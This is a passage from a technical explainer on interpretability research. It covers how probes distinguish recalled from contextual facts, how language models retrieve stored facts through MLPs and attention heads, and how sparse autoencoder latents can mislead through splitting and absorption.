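GPT-3 did equally well in the original and rotated versions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this is very hard to explain if the model uses a lookup table. The argument is strong for compass directions, because the prompt never contained the directions in the test. It is weaker for colors, because the prompt always included the primary colors and the scoring accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red", so a model could earn some of its score by naming the closest example. That strategy still works after rotation, which doesn't change which example is closest, but it doesn't work when colors are assigned at random.

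A model can also fail because it misinterprets the new labels. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on maps with swapped or rotated axes, and checked for this problem with a separate question about which way each direction now pointed. A failure on the main task is informative only if the model passes this check.

The latitude probe could be tested in a similar way. The prompt would describe a fictional map that mirrors the Earth at the equator, so that Oslo lies at 60 degrees south, and then name other cities. A probe that reads stored latitudes would still place Stockholm in the north. If the probe instead gave every city its mirrored latitude, it would be reading values that the model had recalled and then converted to fit the prompt.

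### Probes for recall versus context

A separate probe can try to detect directly whether an answer comes from memory or from the text. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset for this from Wikipedia passages. They used three prompts to test whether the model could name an entity without the passage. If it could, they removed the entity from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the entity in so that the model had to read it.

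Linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had F1 scores of up to 0.96, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that used only the text. The probes were also at least 94% accurate on two other datasets without retraining. But a probe that only detects a relevant passage would also do well on both, because all the answers in one dataset came from a passage and the other dataset had no passages.

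There are two simpler properties that the probe might be detecting. In the training data, the model knew every entity it had to recall and none of those it had to read, so the probe could be detecting whether the model knows the entity. The answer also appeared in the prompt only when the model had to read it. Boer and colleagues tested both possibilities:

- When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. A probe that detects known entities would have attributed them to memory.
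- When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92% to memory. It therefore doesn't react to just any passage.
- When an irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer, the linear probe scored 0.724 and a neural-network probe only 0.541. Both had relied partly on the answer's presence in the prompt, the neural network much more so.

The 87.1% figure can't be checked against a correct answer, because the model could have used either source. Contexts that contradict the model's memory avoid this problem. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gives a model statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and then asks it to complete the same sentence. "Italy" means the model used the text, "France" means it used its memory, and any other answer counts as neither. Boer and colleagues object that such prompts also test how a model resolves conflicts, which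 may differ from how it uses either source alone. The two designs have different weaknesses, so a probe that works on both is more convincing.

### Matching the names

Famous and invented names differ in more than what the model knows about them. Invented names often have more tokens, and matching token counts doesn't remove the other differences. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to regenerate whole names from the activation at the last token. They succeeded for up to 65% of names in the best models, but for only 9% of random three-token sequences. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens. The last token of an unfamiliar name may therefore contain less information about the name, and a probe there may do worse for this reason alone, whether or not the activation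 also signals that the name is unfamiliar.

An invented name can also resemble real ones. "Luca Ferrantini" sounds Italian, and a probe for nationality might respond to that even if no such person exists. Tighidet and colleagues searched the web and Wikipedia to make sure their invented names didn't belong to real people, but this doesn't remove the resemblance. Running the probe on each name without any context shows how it responds to the name alone.

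The simplest remedy is to use every name in every context. If each invented person is an athlete in half of the texts and a dentist in the other half, neither the length of the name nor its associations can explain a difference between the two halves. Swapping contexts doesn't make famous names comparable with invented ones. Obscure real people are a useful third group for that comparison, because the researcher can match their names to the famous ones for length and origin and then check that the model can't state their professions.

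## What studies of factual recall show about lookup

If a probe labels Serena Williams an athlete whatever the text says about her, it is probably reading a fact stored in the language model's weights. Researchers have studied how models retrieve such facts by removing or replacing parts of the computation and measuring how the answer changes. They call the parts that matter a circuit. These studies help explain how a model can store facts separately for each entity and still represent them in a format that one probe can read for every entity.

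### From the name to the answer

The attention mechanism in each layer consists of several heads, which copy information between positions. Each layer also has an MLP, a small neural network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the activation:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output.

An attribute that one layer adds can therefore stay in the activation for later layers to use.

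Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe how models use these parts to recall a fact. Applied to the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the process is roughly as follows:

1. In the first layers, attention copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so the activation there reflects the whole name.
2. MLPs in the early layers add many of Michael Jordan's attributes at that position, such as his sport, his country and his team.
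3. Attention copies information about the question, "plays the sport of", to the last position.
4. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the last position extract the sport from the activation at "Jordan", and the model outputs "basketball".

Since the activation at "Jordan" can't depend on the question that follows, the early layers have to add whatever might be useful later.

Part of the evidence for this account comes from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the input embeddings of the name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored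 one activation to its value from the normal run. The effect of that activation is

effect = P(answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer, with noise).

Restoring the activation at the last token of the name in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by at most 1.6.

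Geva and colleagues instead blocked the last position from attending to other positions, in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 questions it had answered correctly. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the question lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The models therefore seem to move information from the rest of the question to the last position before they extract the answer.

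"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" converts the activation at an entity's name into a ranking of vocabulary words, using the same step that turns the model's final activation into a prediction. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity, after excluding common words. The share was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J when the ranking came from the average of the name's input embeddings. Removing the early MLPs' contributions in GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention's contributions reduced it by less than 30%. Most of the attributes therefore come from the early MLPs rather than from the words in the name.

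Facts aren't stored only in the early layers. When attention extracted the answer, an attention head's own weights also linked the name to the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. A probe at the name could miss a fact that the model stores only in such a head. Geva and colleagues also cite a finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that editing weights far from where a fact appears to be stored can still change the fact. Causal tracing therefore doesn't establish which weights contain a fact, even though it shows which activations matter for the answer.

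### Why one probe can read separately stored facts

Suppose a model has a separate entry for each of 10,000 people, and the entry for person *i* adds this vector to the activation at the person's name:

*vᵢ* = *s*(sport of *i*) + *c*(country of *i*) + *t*(team of *i*).

Here *s*(basketball) is the same vector for every basketball player. The entries are still separate memories, since deleting Michael Jordan's would leave Tim Duncan's unchanged. But a probe whose weights point along *s*(basketball), and at right angles to the other vectors, will recognize every basketball player in the table, including players it wasn't trained on.

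Training should favor using the same vector for basketball across all the players who play it, because the attention heads that extract the sport apply the same weights to every name. If each player's entry represented basketball differently, these heads would need a separate rule for each player. The same reasoning applies to other attributes that later layers have to extract. Training should favor a common format even when one player's sport doesn't help predict another's.

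### Athletes and their sports

A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda studied in detail how Pythia-2.8B looks up an athlete's sport, in a series of posts called *Fact Finding* (2023). They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They required the model to give the correct sport a probability above 50%, to try to exclude athletes whose sport it had only guessed.

One attention head, in layer 16, did most of the extraction. The team multiplied this head's weights by the output weights for the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear probe for the three sports. When they replaced the rest of the model with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. A probe built this way has no training labels, so it can't have memorized any athletes' names from them. It also reads the same information that the model uses to answer.

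This probe could read the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and it did little better after layer 8. It worked nearly as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model retrieves the sport whether or not the preceding text is about sports.

For athletes with two-token names, the team then reduced the model's first two layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Five MLP layers turned this sum into a representation of the athlete's sport with 86% accuracy.

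Google DeepMind explains why the MLPs have to do more than add up evidence from each name. For any linear function *f* of the summed vectors,

*f*(Michael Jordan) + *f*(Tim Duncan) = *f*(Michael Duncan) + *f*(Tim Jordan).

If *f* gives high basketball scores to the two real players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also give a high score to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A model that gives high scores only to the real players has to respond to the combination of first name and surname, which requires a nonlinear step.

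The experiments ruled out the simplest mechanism, in which each neuron in a set recognizes certain full names and adds every known fact about those people at once. The team took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and set each neuron in the five layers to its average value, one neuron at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics he played in, possibly because both facts are years. The MLP layers also depended on each other's output, so they weren't all looking up facts independently.

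A second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into an arbitrary code, and the later ones use that code to look up the athlete's sport. But linear probes trained on 80% of the athletes could predict the sport of the other 20% from the activations that should have been scrambled, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers only partly scramble the names, remains possible.

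The team found a neuron in layer 5 that distinguished baseball players from the others with an AUROC of 0.89. Setting it to its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect came from amplifying information that earlier layers had added. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links", so it wasn't a pure baseball feature.

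### Facts with nothing to generalize

The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to explain how the MLPs find the sport. Google DeepMind argues that this failure should be expected when a task requires pure memorization. You can infer almost nothing about Donovan Mitchell's team from the fact that LeBron James plays for the Lakers. The features available before the lookup are either specific to one person, such as being LeBron James, or shared but irrelevant, such as having the first name George. No intermediate concept helps with the answer, so the best description of the lookup may be a list of names and teams.

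This argument applies to the steps before the model finds the answer. Afterwards, "plays basketball" can be a concept feature. A clean direction for basketball can therefore exist even if the lookup has no structure.

Few real facts are completely unrelated. The post compares many of them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a model has to memorize exceptions like "children". Even an athlete's surname gives some information about the sport, perhaps because some sports have more players from certain cultures. Many more such rules of thumb exist for latitude, since a place's country, language and climate all help to predict it. Studies of athletes may therefore understate how much a model can compute about places.

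The argument also makes a probe's success on held-out athletes easier to interpret. If names contain little information about sports, the model must have retrieved each athlete's sport for a probe to do much better than a text-only baseline. For latitude, the same accuracy could come partly from a rule the model applies to unfamiliar names.

### Answers that add up

The extraction step is less selective than the four-step account suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that Pythia-2.8B answers by adding contributions from several mechanisms, many of which couldn't answer the question alone. The final activation is a sum of the outputs of all heads and MLPs, and the step from that sum to each word's score is nearly linear, so the researchers could calculate how much each head adds to the score for "basketball", and how much of that comes from the name and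 how much from the question.

Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the name as from the question. They extract facts about Michael Jordan, some of them irrelevant. One such head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many possible answers to the question, such as a range of sports, with little regard for who the person is. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote answers of the right kind. These made-up scores show how the sum can be right when neither part is:

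| Word | From the name | From the question | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| basketball | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Chicago | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This complicates probing at the end of a prompt. A probe there may detect "basketball" in the activation while the model is answering a question about countries. This would show that a subject head had copied the sport, but not that the sport determined the answer. A probe for the type of answer, such as "the answer is a sport", could succeed by reading the relation heads' output, which contains almost nothing about the person. Probing at the last token of the name avoids the second problem if the question comes afterwards.

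### Entity cells

The experiments on athletes suggest that a model spreads each person's facts over many neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked instead for what they call entity cells, single neurons that each give the model access to everything it knows about an entity.

They took 200 popular entities and inserted each name into prompts like "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every MLP neuron, they measured the activation at the last token of the name and standardized it using 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

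stability = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*),

where *z* is the standardized activation. A neuron ranks high if it responds strongly to the entity and does so in every prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities, although the model has 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues tested whether recall depends on these neurons by multiplying their activations by factors between 1 and −3. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered the measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated check for this kind of selective loss.

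The opposite test replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity activation, and then set the entity's neuron to a value based on its normal response to the name. It used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, all about entities whose neurons had passed the suppression check. With the right neuron, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions. With another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%, the same as with the average activation alone. Using several neurons instead of one helped with only one additional entity.

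These effects are large, but the procedure favored large effects. Yona and colleagues chose the injection strength separately for each entity, from nine values between 1 and 200, and reported the best result. A factor of −3 also pushes a neuron far outside its usual range, so the suppression test is better evidence that the neuron can disrupt recall than of how much recall normally depends on it.

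How closely the neurons match individual entities is also uncertain. One neuron usually ranked first for misspellings of "Barack Obama", another for "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts, which suggests that these neurons respond to identity rather than spelling. However, the published list assigns one neuron to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, one to Japan and the Empire of Japan, and one to Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond partly to that word. But Mexico and New Mexico, which also share a last word, have different neurons.

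The results were much weaker in other model families. In the table, an entity passes the injection test if the right neuron restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly does better than the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Passed injection, of those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) |
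| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also affected the comparison entity, so the model's high rate of successful injections is hard to interpret. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B also had its top neurons mostly in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects.

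The results may differ from those of the athlete experiments because the models are different, but the methods differ too. Setting a neuron to its average, as Google DeepMind did, is a much milder change than reversing and tripling its activation. Both accounts could also be partly right, with an early neuron identifying the entity and many later ones each adding some of its attributes.

Entity cells would make it easy for a probe to memorize names. If every city had its own neuron at the layer being probed, a linear probe could set each neuron's weight to that city's latitude, but it would fail on any city outside its training data. To succeed on held-out cities, a probe needs something that the cities share, either in the same activations or in a later layer.

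### What the entities share

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map can extract the same attribute from many entities. If *s* is the activation at the end of a name and *o* is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer, they approximated the model's computation as

*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*,

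with one matrix *W* and one vector *b* for the whole relation, such as "plays the instrument". The same map should then turn Miles Davis into "trumpet" and the tuba player Carol Jantsch into "tuba".

They calculated how the model's output changes with small changes in *s* for eight example entities, and averaged the results to get *W*. This differs from a probe, which would be fitted to the right answers. The result is a local linear approximation of the model that tends to underestimate the size of the change, which the number β corrects. They then counted how often the approximation and the full model predicted the same first token for new entities.

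In GPT-J, the map's prediction matched the model's more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. The map worked much less well on the input embeddings, so it depends on attributes that the early layers add. For other relations, such as a company's CEO, the map often failed even on facts that the model answered correctly, which were the only ones tested. The model evidently retrieves some facts without using a simple shared map.

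Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same variation in OLMo-3-7B. The map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. They tried to predict this agreement without giving the predictor the relation. For each entity, they estimated which words the model was likely to produce after prompts such as "France is known for", then checked how high the model's answer to the question about the relation ranked among those words. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the agreement at 0.74. Controlling for how common the answers are and how many entities share each answer raised the correlation to 0.78.

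The attributes that one map reads well thus tend to be those the model associates strongly with the entity. But a map can also score well because there are few possible answers. The map for the gender of a name, where there are only two answers, did 29 percentage points better than Rohweder and colleagues' measure predicted. The map for people's universities did 26 points better than predicted, largely because the model's answer began with the token "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map can match that token without containing any information about where someone studied. Probes that predict only the first token of an answer have the same weakness.

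### Frequency

How often a fact occurs in the training text also seems to matter. According to Rohweder and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that these linear maps work better when the entity and its attribute often occur together in that text. A 2026 study found that such co-occurrence also predicts which facts a model learns, although it doesn't fully explain learning.

A probe may therefore fail on obscure entities because the model never learned the fact, learned it without representing it in the shared format, or didn't recognize the name. Keeping only the entities whose attribute the model can output, as in an alias test, rules out the first cause. Comparing famous and obscure entities within that group then shows how far the shared format extends.

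Because of the frequency effect, famous entities are also the easiest test. Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset excluded places with few Wikipedia views, so probe scores on it may not hold for small towns. If a probe works on famous places but not on obscure ones that the model can locate correctly, that is some evidence that the model forms the shared format fact by fact, through repeated exposure.

### The same selector for new facts

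Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show most directly that memorized facts can share a format, in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained one-layer models on facts about 4,096 invented entities. Each of up to 16 relations assigned every entity a different attribute at random, so knowing one entity's attributes did not help a model predict another's.

A model could store such facts in the weights of its MLP, with an arbitrary vector for each entity. Instead, the trained models stored them mostly in the entities' own vectors. Each vector was close to a sum of the entity's attributes, with a different linear map for each relation:

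entity vector ≈ attribute 1 in format 1 + attribute 2 in format 2 + …

Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each relation on some of the entities and tested it on the others. In models large enough to learn all the facts, the readouts were nearly perfect, and so were Allen-Zhu and Li's probes for their invented people.

To test what the MLP had learned, they froze the trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and gave each entity a new vector that encoded its new attributes in the old formats. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. It had learned to select the requested attribute, whichever facts the vectors contained.

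In the control models, entity vectors stayed random throughout training. These models could also memorize the facts, but for 16 relations they needed vectors at least four times as long (512 numbers instead of 128). Linear readouts from their entity vectors were no better than chance, and the frozen MLP failed on new facts. The shared format takes up less space, which is another reason training would tend to produce it.

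When the vectors were too short to fit everything, the models' wrong answers were usually a different attribute of the right entity. For vectors of 24 to 48 numbers, this was true of about 80% of wrong answers, compared with 0.4% by chance. Ravfogel and colleagues note that these errors resemble hallucinations in language models, but they didn't test the connection.

Real models need more computation to reach this point, because most names span several tokens and their input embeddings can't contain all the facts. The entity vector in the small models therefore corresponds best to the activation after the early MLPs have added attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues probed five language models for 42 relations, testing on entities absent from the probes' training data. The probes did best about 50% to 80% of the way through the layers. They clearly beat always guessing the most common answer,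 but that baseline doesn't account for cues such as a name's cultural origin. The experiments on real models also didn't replace any facts, so they don't show that these models have the same kind of selector.

### What training data decides

The recall circuit may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's probes could barely read employers from the activations at the name when the model had seen only one biography per person, with its sentences in a fixed order. The model could always use the earlier sentences of the biography to predict the employer, so training did little to make the early layers add the employer at the name. When a question mentions only the name, the attention heads then have no employer to extract.

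When the biographies were varied and shuffled, the name was the only reliable clue to a person's attributes. Probing at the name therefore tests whether the model has linked an attribute to the name. If the probe fails for an attribute that the model can produce in some contexts, the next step is to probe at the end of those contexts, where the model may retrieve the fact from other words.

### Adding a circuit to a probe result

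A circuit study can show whether a value comes from memory or from the text. For example, a latitude probe might work both on "Oslo" and on an invented village that the prompt places just north of Oslo. For Oslo, removing the early MLPs' output at the name should make the probe fail, while blocking attention to the preceding text should hardly matter. For the village, blocking attention to the word "Oslo" should make the probe fail. Removing MLP output can also damage the activation in general, so the researcher should check that probes for unrelated properties, such as whether a word is plural, still work.

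Tracing the circuit also helps researchers choose where to probe. At the last token of the name, the early layers have combined the tokens and added attributes, but the model has not yet processed any question that follows. Lookup should make the probe's score rise through the early MLP layers, while a score that is already high at the input embeddings suggests that the probe is using cues in the name.

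If a researcher can find heads that extract the property, a probe made from their weights is stronger evidence than a trained one, because it can't have memorized the facts itself and it reads something the model can use. This works best for attributes that models often have to state, such as a sport or a country. Models rarely have to state a latitude, so there may be no head that extracts it. Training would also put less pressure on the model to represent latitude in the same format for every place, and the probe might have to estimate it from attributes that the model does extract, like the country.

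The circuit alone isn't enough to answer that question. The early layers may add "in Norway", "cold" and "60 degrees north" to the activation at "Oslo" all at once, and removing those layers would destroy a latitude probe's score whichever of these the probe reads. To answer it, we have to examine the individual directions the probe relies on.

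## Deciding whether a single feature stands for an entity or a concept

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine the directions in a model's activations one at a time. An SAE learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction belongs to one unit, called a latent. A latent might stand for a concept, such as European capitals, or for one entity, such as Paris, and the two are easy to confuse.

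### How latents get their labels

For an activation *h*, the SAE first computes how active each latent is:

*fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ · h* + *bᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* and *bᵢ* are learned. It then rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + *c*, where *dᵢ* is the direction of latent *i* and *c* is a constant vector. Training minimizes

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …).

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes latent activity, which leaves most latents at zero. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number active at once is its L0. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes widths from 16,000 to about a million.

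Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard check, in which the language model uses its label to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent. The set mixes texts that activate it with random ones.

Suppose a latent labeled "European capitals" is active only for Paris, Rome and Madrid. In a check that uses activating texts and random texts, the label predicts activation well, because every activating text mentions one of the three cities and random texts rarely mention any capital. The check is unlikely to include a text about Warsaw, for which the label would wrongly predict activation.

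Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such failures by having a language model write new texts similar to a latent's examples. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the standard check, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, so badly written texts don't explain most of these failures. But this test could also miss the problem with the three-city latent, because new texts modeled on its examples would probably mention the same three cities.

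A feature's automatic label can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that distinguished Italian entities from others with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### A coverage test for entities

A better test uses names that the label didn't come from, and counts entities instead of tokens:

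1. List about 20 entities that fit the label and 20 that nearly fit, leaving out every name in the top examples. For European capitals, the near misses could be ten other European cities, such as Milan, and ten capitals elsewhere, such as Lima.
2. Put every name into the same ten sentences on different topics, and record the latent's activity at the last token of the name.
3. Count the latent as active for an entity if it is active in at least half of the sentences.
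4. Calculate recall (the share of fitting entities for which the latent is active) and precision (the share of entities activating it that fit).
5. Add the names from the top examples back in, and calculate how much of the total activity comes from the three strongest entities.

This made-up example applies the test to two latents labeled "European capitals". A sample of ordinary text mentions these capitals 1,000 times: Paris 450 times, Rome 200, Madrid 150, and 20 others ten times each. Latent A activates at strength 8 for Paris, Rome and Madrid, and at strength 2 for Vienna. Latent B activates at strength 5 for Rome, Madrid and 17 of the 20 others, but not for Paris.

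| | Latent A | Latent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall over the 1,000 mentions | 81% | 52% |
| Recall over the 20 held-out capitals | 5% | 85% |
| Near misses that activate it | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Precision over held-out entities | 100% (1 of 1) | 85% (17 of 20) |
| Share of activity from the top three capitals | 92% | 16% |

Latent A covers few capitals beyond three famous cities, but it looks like the better detector when we count mentions instead of entities, because those three cities account for most of the mentions. Its perfect precision is uninformative, since it comes from Vienna alone. Latent B is much more general, though with only 20 capitals the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 64% to 95%. If its three near misses are Milan, Barcelona and Munich, "large European cities" might be a better label. We could test that with a longer list of non-capitals.

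An F1 score alone can hide low recall. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent with perfect precision reaches 0.4 with a recall of 25%.

The sentences should vary in language and in what the name refers to, as well as in topic. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French. To test whether a latent responds to the city or just to the word "Paris", the researcher can write sentences about Paris Hilton or the town in Texas. The words that show which Paris is meant have to come before the name, as in "In Texas, the town of Paris".

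Some latents also change their meaning from text to text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In one text, a pair of these latents seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer, but in another it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference, so a label based on either text would be wrong for the other.

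A researcher can also start from the concept and look for the latent that fits it best. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give a different result from starting with a latent and looking for the concept that fits it best. For example, the best latent for tigers may also respond to cars. The researcher should choose the latent with one list of entities and test it with another, since a few of the thousands of latents will fit any short list by chance.

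### Splitting and absorption

Latent B's failure on Paris may come from the way SAEs are trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains how this happens, using latents for the first letter of a word as examples.

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents replace a general one. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". This does little harm because each latent follows a clear rule and a researcher can combine them. In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but has exceptions that nobody would guess from its label.

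Suppose the model has a direction *s* for "starts with S" and a direction *t* for the word "short". The activation at "short" contains *s* + *t*. An SAE could represent this with an S latent for *s* and a "short" latent for *t*, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. If the direction of the "short" latent is *s* + *t* instead, the S latent can stay off for this word, and the total falls to 1. The reconstruction is exactly the same, and the S latent still activates on "snake" and "sun".

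Chanin and colleagues prove that training favors this solution. If "short" makes up a share *p* of all tokens and other S words a share *q*, the average activity is

*p*(2 − δ) + *q*,

where δ goes from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. Increasing δ always lowers the penalty and never makes the reconstruction worse. The proof assumes directions at right angles and fixed strengths, but experiments with varying strengths still produced partial absorption, where the general latent becomes weaker instead of turning off.

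They found this case in a Gemma Scope SAE. Its main latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive for "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to a linear probe's direction for S as the main latent's, but its activity was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent does when active. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. After they removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

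A concept latent can also fail to activate for a name that has its own latent. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different widths on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active for "she", "girl" and female names like "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active for "Lily", which had its own latent. Concept latents therefore probably miss famous entities most often, because these appear often enough in the SAE's training text to get their own latents.

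### The effect of width and sparsity

The absorption rate is the number of words whose first letter another latent has absorbed, divided by the number of words that a linear probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent takes over.

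Rates also vary by letter. *C²R* (2026), which adds a training penalty against splitting and absorption, reports rates below 0.1 for the rare letters Q, J and X. Across all 26 letters, rates rose slightly with letter frequency, but the evidence for this trend is weak.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Absorption got worse with width in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced. These SAEs have to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include it. The small set has no separate latent for "Lily", so reconstructing the activation with it requires a latent that covers all female names, including "Lily". This design makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate.

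In Tian and colleagues' tests, average sensitivity still fell with width for Matryoshka SAEs, as it did for the other six designs. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about large SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, arguing that general features lost to splitting should return once an SAE is wide enough, if its sparsity is right. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features found with 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. For a hierarchy of cities, countries and continents, the SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest widths, and some general features did disappear and then return as width increased.

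This is encouraging for anyone looking for a "Europe" latent, but it doesn't contradict the results on absorption, because a latent can match a general feature well and still miss some cases, as the S latent does with an F1 of 0.81. Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, may also behave differently from the inner layers of a language model.

A very strong sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect and leave only the general latent. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when one shared direction for a family such as fruit gives a lower loss than separate directions for apple, banana and pear. In their model, this happens when the penalty λ exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of family members active at once and α is the size of what distinguishes them. Above that threshold, a missing "apple" latent is weak evidence that the model has no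 separate representation of apples, because the penalty could explain its absence.

### Features with more than one dimension

Splitting is harder to avoid when a feature has several dimensions, as a position on a map does. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that if an SAE can activate only one latent at a time for a two-dimensional feature, the number of latents it needs grows at least in proportion to 1/error. Two latents would be enough if both could be active at once, but adding more would still lower the activity penalty.

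They found this kind of splitting in Mistral-7B, which represents the months of the year as a ring. Of the 77 latents they identified as responding to month names, the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activity. Their design, which gives each feature a small group of directions, reduced absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

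A latent's activation can't be negative, so even a single dimension needs two latents if it takes both positive and negative values. Sun and colleagues found that very active latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions.

Even if a model represents true coordinates, an SAE trained on it could therefore produce latents that look like "in Scandinavia" or "in East Africa", each covering part of the map. Finding such latents doesn't show that a latitude probe is adding up region features.

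### When a gap in the latent isn't a gap in the concept

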